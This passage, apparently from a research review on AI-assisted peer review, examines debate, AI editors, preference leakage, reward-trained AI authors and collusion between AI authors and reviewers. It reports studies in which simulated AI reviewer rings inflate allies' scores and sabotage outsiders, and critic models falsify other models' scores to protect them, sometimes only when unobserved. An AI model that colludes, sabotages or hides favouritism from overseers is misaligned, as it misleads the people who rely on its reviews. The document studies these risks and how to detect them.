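Debate works only if the critic can find the flaw and the argument ends in something the judge can verify. Two models with the same blind spot would both miss the flaw. Verification is plausible for a proof or a number in a table, but much less so for a dispute over whether a result is important.

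Xie and colleagues provide some evidence that disputes are easier to judge when the facts can be verified. They had eight models act as judges in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The models read excerpts from both sides' arguments, one of which misstated a procedural fact, such as how a lower court had ruled. The case files contained the correct fact. The models repeated the false version in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. This may overstate how well they check the files, since some rulings may have relied on training data instead.

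The closest test in peer review is the rebuttal stage of ReviewerToo, and its results are discouraging. The table compares three personas before and after they read the author agent's reply. (Sahu and colleagues label the underlying figures as error rates, but those figures match the reported accuracies only if they are shares of correct decisions, so the table converts them.)

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepts, before → after | Accepted papers it rejects, before → after |
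|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 32% → 56% | 24% → 12% |
| Pedagogical | 11% → 50% | 51% → 24% |
| Empiricist | 13% → 52% | 55% → 27% |

The reviewers became much more generous to both good and bad papers, and their balanced accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. The author agent could promise new experiments but had not run any, so the reviewers were responding only to its arguments. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to defer to the person they are talking to.

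This was not a full debate, because the reviewers were judging a dispute they were part of and nobody had a reason to attack the rebuttal. A better test would let a separate critic respond last and have an uninvolved judge decide.

Using different models for the two sides may not be enough to avoid shared blind spots. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a system in which some agents propose a verdict on a claim and an auditor checks it. Replacing a Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 164, which could easily be chance. The checks did not become more independent either, because the two models made very similar mistakes. Their error consistency was 0.78, higher than for any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes.

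Another problem with larger groups is that most members can be wrong together. Xie and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which agents with correlated errors formed a majority that suppressed a correct minority. They also cite experiments by Anthropic in which each agent held part of the evidence and the groups did not reliably combine the decisive pieces. This is a concern for panels with assigned roles, because if only one critic reads the code and finds a fatal bug, its review may be weighed against several favourable ones from the other critics.

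### Can an AI editor do better than a formula?

An editor can in principle side with that lone critic, because it can read the reasons behind each review. Alharbi tested this in an August 2026 audit of 165 ICLR papers. The editor was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had also written some of the reviews. It read each paper with a pair of AI reviews and decided whether to accept it. Its decisions matched ICLR's for 60.6% of the pairs, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper whose review scores averaged at least 6.

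The comparison is limited because the rule probably accepted nearly every paper. The AI reviewers gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, even those that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Accepting all 165 papers would also give an accuracy of 60.6% if ICLR had accepted 100 of them. The editor had the full paper but failed to correct its reviewers' leniency. However, the audit cannot show whether an editor would beat averaging if the reviews separated good papers from bad ones.

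Xie and colleagues took 118 ICLR papers that human reviewers had clearly liked or disliked and had a model write four new reviews of each. Three vague reviews argued against ICLR's decision, and one detailed review argued for it. An AI area chair read the paper, the reviews and the authors' rebuttal and made a recommendation. An AI program chair then made the final decision using the same material.

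The eight models followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of these decisions reflected the models' own opinions, since they disagreed with ICLR on 31% of the papers when they saw no reviews. The reviews therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the average, 47 points of GLM's result and none of Opus's.

When two detailed reviews faced two vague ones, the chairs sided with the detailed reviews more often than their reading of the paper alone would predict, whichever way those reviews argued. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the chairs were more likely to follow vague reviews over a single detailed one as the number of vague reviews grew: 28% of the time with two, 53% with three and 62% with four. Hiding the scores made almost no difference, so the chairs were responding to the reviews' arguments rather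 than averaging scores.

Adding the program chair did not help, because it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions. Xie and colleagues had more success when they told the chairs to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes. The chairs then followed the vague majority only 28% of the time. The instructions also made them less willing to follow a detailed majority that agreed with ICLR (91% of decisions, down from 99%), so part of the improvement came from a general reluctance to side with the majority.

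Wei and colleagues' preprint shows that several editors can all make the same mistake if they rely on the same reviews. According to Newsroom America, nine AI adjudicators read AI reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. Across the study, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and 5.8% after reading human ones.

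The gap shows that what the adjudicators read had a large effect on their verdict, so their unanimity is much weaker evidence than nine separate readings of the paper would be. The human reviews had influenced the conference's decisions, which gave them the same advantage here as in the ICLR comparisons. The adjudicators may also have been right about some of the papers on which they overruled the conference, because a rejection does not prove that a paper is wrong or unimportant, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees showed.

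## Collusion when authors and reviewers share training

Collusion occurs when an author and a reviewer coordinate in a way that serves them but undermines the review's purpose. An AI reviewer that overlooks a flaw or falls for persuasive writing, but honestly reports what it finds, is not colluding. Collusion doesn't require the author and reviewer to exchange messages or agree on anything, since two copies of one model can each follow the rule "go easy on work like mine". A few companies' models now both write and review papers, so an AI author's paper can easily go to a reviewer with some of the same training.

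### One bad paper, three explanations

Suppose an AI author writes a paper about predicting which patients will return to hospital. Some patients appear in both the training data and the test data, so the reported accuracy is much too high. An AI reviewer gives the paper 8 out of 10 and the conference accepts it. Researchers can't tell from the score and the decision why the flawed paper was rated highly and accepted, but they could rerun the review with a changed paper.

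| Explanation | What happened | Reviewer's response if the paper states the overlap plainly | Response if the plain version also seems to come from an unrelated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated error | Neither model realizes that the overlap matters | No objection | No objection |
| One-sided gaming | The author hides the overlap behind vague wording | Objects | Objects |
| Collusion | The reviewer notices the overlap but protects a related author | No objection | Objects |

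The last row does not prove collusion, because a reviewer might find a claim more convincing in a familiar style and so overlook a flaw that it would have caught in a less familiar one. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that the reviewer had identified the flaw, such as a mention in its private notes.

A reviewer can notice a flaw and accept the paper anyway without colluding. Reviewers often did this in Jiang and colleagues' study of fabricated papers, which excluded collusion by design, but they stated their concerns openly in their reviews. A colluding reviewer would treat the same flaw differently depending on who the author was.

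### How human rings work

Human reviewers have colluded at computer science conferences. Littman (2021) described a ring at an unnamed AI conference in Communications of the ACM. Large conferences let reviewers read titles and abstracts and bid for the papers they are qualified to review. Members of the ring told each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hid their conflicts of interest and bid for each other's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote very positive reviews. Some sent threatening emails to honest reviewers, and some changed their display names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

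The program chairs discovered the collusion ring and spent many hours documenting it. Littman relied on their conclusions, and the details remain private. He warned that without better investigative tools, the field might never hold colluders accountable.

Researchers have since tried to detect rings automatically. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen and Shah, 2024) tested fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids. In one set, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of each other's papers without detection. Bids are ambiguous because honest researchers in a small specialty also bid for each other's work. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding, therefore recommends checking whether suspicious bids also lead to reciprocal assignments and unusual scores. It treats even that combination as a reason to investigate, not as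 direct evidence of misconduct.

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) takes another approach, looking for suspected rings by how a group's reviews change which papers the conference accepts. For example, if five reviewers have four papers accepted, but would have only one accepted without the scores the five gave, the chairs have reason to look more closely.

Conferences can also make collusion harder through the way they assign papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) defines a ring as a cycle, in which A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's, and studies how to assign papers without such cycles. Random assignment also helps, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, show with a simple formula. If an author has *m* allies in a pool of *A* reviewers that includes the author, and each paper gets *R* reviewers at random, then

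*expected number of allies reviewing the paper = R × m / (A − 1)*

If each paper's four reviewers are drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, a paper by a member of a 20-person ring will have on average 4 × 19 / 9,999 ≈ 0.008 reviewers from the ring. In simulations, such a ring got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the conference granted 30% of the ring members' bids, the figure rose to 71.0%.

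Random assignment limits collusion among human reviewers because a ring is a tiny part of a large pool. It would give much less protection if every reviewer that runs on the author's model favored the author's paper. If 40% of reviewers run on that model, the chance that a paper gets at least one of them among its four reviewers is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%, however large the conference is. If a single model reviews every paper, authors who use that model are certain to have it as a reviewer.

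### Degrees of shared training

How worrying such a meeting is depends on what the two models have in common. From weak to strong, an author and a reviewer can share:

1. **Data.** The two models learned from many of the same texts, or one learned from the other's output.
2. **A base model.** Both started from the same general-purpose model, and their developers then trained them separately for different tasks.
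3. **Weights.** They are the same model with different instructions. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)
4. **A reward.** Training rewards both of them for the same outcome.

Sharing data, a base model or weights makes two models similar, but only a shared reward gives them the same incentive. Suppose a company trains a research agent together with its in-loop reviewer and rewards both whenever a draft passes review. The easiest way for both to earn the reward is for the reviewer to pass every draft. If the company instead rewarded the reviewer for each real flaw it found, the two would have opposing incentives even if their weights were identical.

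In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how a judge's favouritism changes with some of these relationships. In their main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers, giving each large model a "student". Both large models then judged the two students' answers to new questions.

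*favour for a student = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges*

The leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If each student had a win rate of 62% with its own judge and 38% with the other judge, its average win rate would be 50%, and the leakage score would be (62 − 50) / 50 = 24%.

| How the judge is related to the student | Leakage score |
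|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose which of two training answers was better | 5.2% |

Judges generally favoured students more when the two were more closely related. The setup in the last row is closest to a shared reward, because the student learned to produce what the judge prefers, and the score in that row is fairly low. But nobody rewarded the judge for the student's success, so the experiment doesn't test the case where both gain.

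These figures all come from one pair of teachers, but with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the score was close to zero. The score also compares two judges with each other, not with the truth. If GPT-4o favors thorough answers and Gemini favors short ones, each will rate the student that learned its habits higher, and neither is clearly wrong. The effect was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, and larger on writing and programming. If the same holds for papers, related reviewers would be less biased about whether a proof is valid than about whether a result is interesting.

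Models can pass on traits through shared data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers. Another model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats too. In principle, a preference for a certain kind of author could spread the same way, and nobody would find it by reading the training data. But the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, the experiments provide little evidence about models trained in full.

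### The argument for collusion

The case for expecting AI reviewers to collude with related AI authors rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer can recognize related work.
2. It is disposed to favour that work.
3. It can act on this without an agreement.
4. It leaves no visible trace.

There is some evidence for each premise, but very little direct evidence for the conclusion. None of the experiments described here found an AI reviewer that identified a flaw and then hid it to help a related AI author.

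### Recognizing related work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of a news article and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

A reviewer normally scores one paper at a time, with no second version to compare. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time, the models got worse at recognizing their own writing, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to a useful degree. Even GPT-4 rarely said a text was its own, including when it was.

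Newer models did no better in a larger test. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a text and a list of the ten possible authors. The models named the right author 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. When asked only whether they had written the text, they were right about 82% of the time for 100-word texts and 72% for 500-word texts, but always answering "no" would have scored 90%. The decline with length matters here because papers are much longer.

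The models in this test attributed almost every text to the GPT or Claude families, apparently because they associate those families with good writing. A reviewer with this habit might favour papers it believes a leading model wrote, but this would benefit any author who writes well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a similar result by Davidson and colleagues, in which models picked the answer they thought was best, regardless of who had written it.

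However, the text contains the information a reviewer would need to recognize a related model's work. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites work showing that programs built for the purpose can identify, with high accuracy, which model wrote a text. Li, Sun and colleagues trained such a program to tell apart the answers of three student models. It was right 82.4% of the time, while the students' own teacher models did no better than chance. Current models therefore seem poor at recognizing related models by default, but a developer could probably train them to do it, on purpose or by accident. If a paper names the model that wrote it, the reviewer doesn't need this ability.

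### Favouring it

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. One way to separate the two is

*self-preference = (judge's score for its own work − true score) − (judge's score for a similar model's work − true score)*

Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 and another model's answer 6, while experts give them 7.5 and 6. The judge puts its own answer 2 points ahead, but the experts put it only 1.5 ahead, so the self-preference is 0.5. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how far a judge overrates its own answers, using trusted judgments as the true score. A reviewer that was lenient to everyone would also overrate its own answers, so it is useful to subtract how far it overrates other models' answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It measures how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer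 than an equally poor answer from a similar model.

Much of models' apparent bias toward their own answers disappears once researchers control for quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. But when the stronger models had answered a question wrongly, they were especially likely to favour their own answer, a harmful bias that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced.

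That remaining bias doesn't require favoritism, because a model that would give a wrong answer itself will naturally mark that answer as correct. The same explanation fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, including models from other companies (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy). Such correlated errors would let bad papers through even if no reviewer could recognize work by a related model.

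Experiments that label each text with its author provide better evidence that models favour text because of who they think wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues told models who had written each summary, then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. On the other set there was no clear change, and Llama 2 showed no clear change on either. The researchers also found that training a model to recognize its own summaries strengthened its preference for them, but they say this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference.

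Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score selections in a task with no right answer (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after the researchers controlled for quality. When the researchers labeled selections of equal quality, the judges raised the scores of those labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

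An AI reviewer that is told its own model wrote a paper might favour that paper, even if it could never have worked this out from the text. Removing the name of the author's model before review should reduce this bias.

It is still unclear from real conference reviews whether AI-assisted reviews favour papers that the same model helped write. Sharma and colleagues found little sign that AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers in general, but their detector can't tell whether the same model helped with both the paper and the review.

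### Acting without an agreement

Copies of a model might be able to collude without communicating, whereas members of a human collusion ring have to tell each other which papers to favour. A reviewer could reason that a copy in its position would make the same choice, so if it favours related authors, related reviewers elsewhere will too. This requires the reviewer to care whether related authors succeed. A conference's AI reviewer normally gains nothing when a paper is accepted, unless its training included a common reward.

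In the closest experiment, Li, Li and colleagues had language models play a game as both authors and reviewers. Each simulated conference had 50 agents, all running the same model, either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.7-Flash. The researchers assigned ten of the agents to two rings of five. Over ten rounds, ring members gave their allies' papers the top score 83% to 100% of the time when they could.

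This shows that models will collude when someone sets up the collusion for them. The instructions stated the payoffs and offered the inflated score as an option, and the agents chose from a list of actions instead of reviewing real papers. In a version where DeepSeek agents could form their own alliances, they accepted only 20% of proposals but kept 69% to 93% of the promises they made.

Ring members also sabotaged outsiders' papers. With a fixed limit on submissions, DeepSeek's ring members gave rivals' papers deliberately low scores in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. They still did so 39% of the time when the researchers told them to care only about their own papers, which removed the reason to sabotage on the ring's behalf. A simulated agent that maximized its own acceptances showed no such difference between ring members and other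 reviewers.

The ring members sabotaged outsiders that ran on the same model as they did. The agents treated each other as allies because of an arbitrary group label, not because they had identical weights. They may not have known that they were all copies, so the game is weak evidence about what a reviewer would do if it recognized a copy of itself. But it suggests that telling agents who is on their side may matter more than whether they share training.

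Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments outside peer review in which critic models falsified other models' scores without being told to protect them, in some cases only when they thought no human was watching.

### Leaving no trace

Human collusion rings leave evidence such as bids on papers, duplicate accounts and emails. An AI reviewer that receives its papers from the organizers may leave none of these, and if it deliberately hides a flaw, its review looks just like one from a reviewer that missed the flaw. The flaw might appear in the model's logged reasoning, but what actually influenced the score might be missing from it.

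It is much harder to hide favour across many papers, and organizers can rerun an AI reviewer under different conditions, which they can't do with a person. They could take papers by two AI authors, A and B, and have both models review all of them:

*total favour for related work = (A's score for A's papers − B's score for A's papers) − (A's score for B's papers − B's score for B's papers)*

Suppose reviewer A gives A's papers an average of 7 and B's papers 6, while reviewer B gives both sets 5. The reviewers' combined preference for their own papers is (7 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 1 point. A's general leniency cancels out because it raises both sets of scores. The two sets of papers should be of similar quality, since otherwise a reviewer that uses a narrower range of scores could produce the same pattern.

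A positive total would show favour but not collusion, because the reviewer might share the author's taste. Researchers could next plant the same serious errors in both sets of papers and count how often each reviewer reports them. If A reports an error in B's papers, does not report it in its own, and identifies it when asked about the passage separately, innocent explanations become much less likely. A model that behaves better when a paper looks like a test could still pass, so the papers would have to look like ordinary submissions.

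A conference could also reduce the risk without knowing its cause, by having a model from another company review each paper. But it would have to rely on authors to say which model they used, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that models from different companies can still share mistakes.

Rewriting papers in a neutral style before review is a less certain remedy. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model remove the stylistic traits from students' answers, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. In a separate test against human judgments, paraphrasing did not help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked better, reducing the bias from 17.8 to 7.3. This bias measures how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the related model than the other one. A conference could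 make a similar adjustment only if it had papers by related and unrelated AI authors that human experts had already judged.

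## What repeated AI authorship and review do to scientific standards

Scientific standards can shift even if no reviewer colludes with an author. Authors learn what gets papers accepted and write more of it, while developers train new AI reviewers on accepted papers and past reviews. A mistake in one review affects one paper, but if authors and reviewers keep learning from each other, the same mistake can change what a whole field treats as good work. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, which can show how standards might change but not whether they are changing at a real conference.

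### What models learn from human papers

Three norms are especially at risk. Authors should report failed experiments as well as successful ones. They should compare a new method with the best existing ones and tune them all with equal care. Reviewers should judge a paper by its evidence, even when it contradicts the accepted view.

A language model first learns from human text how far scientists follow these norms. By learning to predict published papers, it learns what a normal results section looks like. Developers may then train it on human reviews. The AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026), for example, receives part of its reward for giving papers scores close to the human average.

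Published papers are often bad examples to follow. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of psychology papers in which 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish regardless of the results. Researchers may choose that format for riskier hypotheses, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

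Lee argues that a model trained on such papers will be biased toward predicting that experiments succeed and, as a reviewer, may not recognize failure. This is plausible but untested. Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials to see whether they overestimate how often trials succeed.

AI authors do not always copy the worst habits in the literature. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies of agents doing machine learning research and finds no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments. Some collaborators instead complained that an agent had settled on a negative result too early. Two cases are too few to show what agents usually do, and neither agent had spent many rounds learning from a reviewer.

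### Training an author on a reviewer's score

Developers can make an AI author learn directly from an AI reviewer by using the review score as a reward. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built an early system of this kind from two models. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, learned from the reviews of about 4,200 ICLR 2024 submissions. The author, CycleResearcher, learned from about 12,700 accepted machine learning papers. Training then repeated four steps:

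1. The author model receives a list of references and writes three papers based on it.
2. The reviewer model simulates several reviewers for each paper and averages their scores.
3. Training makes the author more likely to write papers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write papers like the lowest-scoring one.
4. The updated author writes new papers for the next round.

The third step adjusts the author to reduce this quantity:

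*loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the winner − average log-probability of the loser) − γ)*

The log-probabilities measure how likely the author model is to write each paper, averaged over the paper's length. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how much a difference counts, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. A second term, left out here, keeps the model from producing repetitive text. The scientific quality of the papers affects the loss only through the reviewer's choice of winner.

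To save time, Weng and colleagues also had the author model make up the experimental results in these papers, so no paper could score higher for having better experiments. This training can teach the model what convincing results look like, but not how to obtain them. It also doesn't reward the model for reporting a failure, unless the reviewer happens to favor papers that do.

Training the AI author on CycleReviewer's scores raised its average score from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Having it write 100 papers and keeping the one that CycleReviewer scored highest raised the score much more. Three human experts then scored papers selected in the same way, along with papers by the AI Scientist.

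| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer rated the selected papers far above accepted human-written papers, which it scored 5.69 on average. The experts rated the selected papers below the ICLR submission average of 5.5.

Some of the 2.2-point gap is ordinary leniency, since CycleReviewer also scored the AI Scientist's papers 0.7 points higher than the experts did. The other 1.5 points are about what one would expect from selecting papers by CycleReviewer's score. The top-scoring paper out of 100 is probably one of the better ones, but it probably also has features the reviewer overrates. The comparison is rough, because each expert scored only ten papers of each kind and the two columns may not cover the same papers. The experts also did not score any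 papers from before the reward training, so nobody knows whether the 0.24 points that training added were deserved.

### Why scores can rise without better science

When a reward has several parts, training tends to improve the easiest part first. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), an example from outside peer review, developers rewarded a medical search agent for correct answers and, to a smaller extent, for using the right format. During training, the format score rose steadily while the correctness score fluctuated without improving. Both scores rose when the developers counted the format only if the answer was correct. A reviewer could likewise give credit for presentation only after the results are confirmed, but this would require someone to check them.

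The same pressure affects authors who choose how to spend their time. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this choice as

*payoff = f(e) + (1 − c) × g × (1 − e)*

Here *e* is the share of an author's effort that goes into getting the science right, and *f(e)* is the reward for that effort. The share of papers that reviewers check properly is *c*, and *g* is how well polish is rewarded when they don't.

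As an invented example, suppose *f(e) = e − e²/2*, so that each extra hour on the science adds less than the one before. The author's best choice is then *e* = 1 − (1 − *c*) × *g*. If reviewers check half the papers and *g* is 0.8, the author spends 60% of the effort on the science. If writing tools double *g* to 1.6, that share falls to 20%. If reviewers are then so overloaded that they check only a third of papers, the share falls to zero.

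This argument holds only if polishing a paper takes effort away from the science. But laundering a paper takes so little effort that an author may not have to neglect the science. In that case, scores would still become a worse guide to quality, but the research might be no worse than before.

### An AI referee that filters out dissent

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a mathematical model to study what happens when an AI referee prefers papers that agree with it. Many papers address one yes-or-no question, and an AI summary reports the majority answer among the papers that pass review. The model uses five symbols:

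- *θ* is the true answer, either 0 or 1.
- *s* is the share of papers whose authors simply adopt the AI's answer.
- *q* is the probability that any other paper, which Kuhle calls careful, reaches the true answer. It is above one half, and careful papers make their mistakes independently.
- *p* is the probability that the AI's own answer is true, also above one half.
- *r* is the probability that the AI referee accepts a paper that disagrees with the AI. It accepts every paper that agrees.

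Suppose there are 1,000 papers and the AI is wrong, with *s* = 0.2, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5. The 200 AI-written papers all give the wrong answer, and the referee accepts them. Of the 800 careful papers, 160 are also wrong, and the referee accepts these too because they match the AI's answer. The other 640 are right, but the referee accepts only 320 of them. The accepted literature therefore has 360 wrong papers and 320 right ones, so the summary is wrong. Without the referee, the right answer would have had a majority of 640 to 360.

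In general, the right answer wins when the AI is wrong if

*(1 − s)qr > s + (1 − s)(1 − q)*

The left side is the share of papers that are right and get past the referee, and the right side is the share that are wrong. Solving for *s* gives Kuhle's threshold:

*s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))*

| Chance that the referee accepts a dissenting paper (*r*) | Threshold for the share of AI-written papers, when *q* = 0.8 |
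|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0 |

If *r* is below 0.25, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when nobody uses AI to write papers. The filter doesn't harm the summary on questions the AI gets right. If *p* is 0.9, a summary above the threshold is wrong on one question in ten, and everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes.

Cheaper writing can push a field over the threshold without any change in how many authors copy the AI. If *m* is the share of authors who copy, *c* is now the cost of writing a paper and *d* is the cost of doing independent research for it, then

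*s = m(c + d) / (c + md)*

If a fifth of authors copy the AI instead of doing the research, and writing a paper takes as much work as the research, a third of papers are AI-written. If writing takes a tenth as much work, the share rises to 73%, because authors who skip the research can produce far more papers than those who do it.

The result depends heavily on assuming that *r* is the same whether a dissenting paper is right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, every paper that disagrees with an AI's wrong answer is right. A referee that examined the evidence well would accept most of these papers, and the threshold would stay close to 0.375. A low *r* describes a referee that compares each paper with the answer it already has. Kuhle does not estimate *r* from real reviews.

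The threshold also depends on AI-written papers sharing the AI's mistakes. An agent that runs its own experiments could get a result that contradicts its model's prediction. If AI-written papers repeated the AI's answer only half the time and were otherwise as reliable as careful ones, the threshold without a filter would double to 0.75. The summary also counts every paper equally, whereas a good reader would give one decisive experiment more weight than ten weak ones.

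Kuhle's remedy is to have AI summaries draw on preprints (papers posted online without peer review), which amounts to setting *r* to 1. This would not help once more than 37.5% of papers were AI-written, and preprint servers could also be overwhelmed by AI-written papers. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge in AI-generated submissions.

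The AI in Kuhle's model keeps the same answer throughout. If developers trained its successor on the accepted papers, a wrong answer could become more entrenched, but the model does not include that step.

### How bad habits could reinforce each other

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model peer review as a game in which authors and reviewers gradually switch to whichever strategy benefits them more. Authors choose between research designed to get accepted and exploratory research, which is riskier but may discover more. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment based on outward signs of merit. People and AI systems can use any of these strategies, so the researchers are not assuming that AI reviewers are careless.

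In the main example, getting a paper accepted is worth 1 to its author, and the other values are:

| Type of research | Cost to the author | Acceptance rate with careful review | Acceptance rate with quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

If *y* is the share of reviews that are quick and *x* is the share of authors who aim for acceptance, then

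*author's advantage from aiming for acceptance = −0.1 + 0.4y*

*reviewer's advantage from quick review = −0.2 + 0.4x*

Reviewers gain more from reviewing quickly as more authors aim for acceptance, because papers designed for acceptance add to reviewers' workload. Authors start to abandon exploration once more than 25% of reviews are quick, and reviewers start to abandon careful checking once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. If both shares are below these levels, the field moves towards exploration and careful review. If both are above, it moves towards papers designed for acceptance and quick reviews, and stays there.

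In between, the outcome can depend on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. If both shares are 40%, for example, authors are moving towards seeking acceptance while reviewers are moving towards checking carefully.

Both stable outcomes have an acceptance rate of 65%, so a conference could not tell them apart by counting publications. But if an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and the other kind has a value of 0.6, the average value per submission is 0.65 in the good outcome and 0.39 in the bad one. This 40% loss follows from the assumed value of 0.6. If the assumed value were 1.2, the outcome labeled bad would be the better one, at 0.78.

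The game is more useful for showing why partial reforms might fail. Once quick review is the norm, a reviewer who switches to careful checking does more work for no reward, and an author who switches to exploration gets fewer papers accepted. In the example, a conference could change this by arranging independent careful reviews for more than 75% of submissions, or by paying reviewers more than 0.2 for careful work. A temporary payment could also work, but only if it lasted until careful review and exploration could continue without it.

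Careful reviewing may not be enough to maintain scientific standards if AI makes papers much easier to produce. In a model by Liu and colleagues, when acceptance-seeking authors could submit twice as many papers, authors did better by aiming for acceptance even if every review was careful. But when the researchers removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both starting points they tested led to careful review. The model's numbers are illustrative and were not measured at a conference.

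### Repeated revision and critical papers

In the LLM-REVal simulation, whose AI reviewer favoured AI-written papers, Li and colleagues had a model revise each rejected paper in response to its AI reviews and then resubmitted it, up to five times. The first revision added about a third of a point, which lifted the average scores of both AI-written and human-written papers just above the acceptance threshold. Because only rejected papers were revised, part of the rise may come from unluckily low scores in the first round. The AI reviewer had accepted every AI-written paper after two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers were still unaccepted after five.

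The low-scoring human-written papers were disproportionately about critical topics such as bias, risk and the limitations of existing methods. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts had more negative words, while AI-written papers scored higher. The AI-written abstracts kept a positive tone even when they contained many such words. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer undervalues critical work, especially if the authors present it negatively.

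If so, authors could learn over many rounds to soften their criticism or choose safer topics, which would damage the norm of openness to dissent. But the evidence is only a correlation in a small sample. Real ICLR reviewers had scored the papers that never got in at about 5 out of 10, and ICLR itself had accepted one of them. Most may have been mediocre papers that could not get in through revisions to the text alone.

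### Papers that grow more alike

Laundering raised AI review scores and also made papers more similar to each other. Baumann and colleagues compared the abstracts and introductions of the ICLR papers they studied, using the same similarity measure as for reviews. The average similarity between two papers rose 6.5%, from 0.497 before laundering to 0.529 after. AI reviews of the same paper also became slightly more alike, with their average similarity rising by 0.009.

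These measurements come from real papers but cover only one round of rewriting. Baumann and colleagues fear an "intellectual monoculture" in which every paper follows the style that AI reviewers reward. The measure cannot show whether the papers' ideas became more alike or only their wording. A common style could even help readers, as long as it left room for unusual arguments and negative results. The sample size is also unclear, because the comparison covers 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs.

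### How AI review could raise standards

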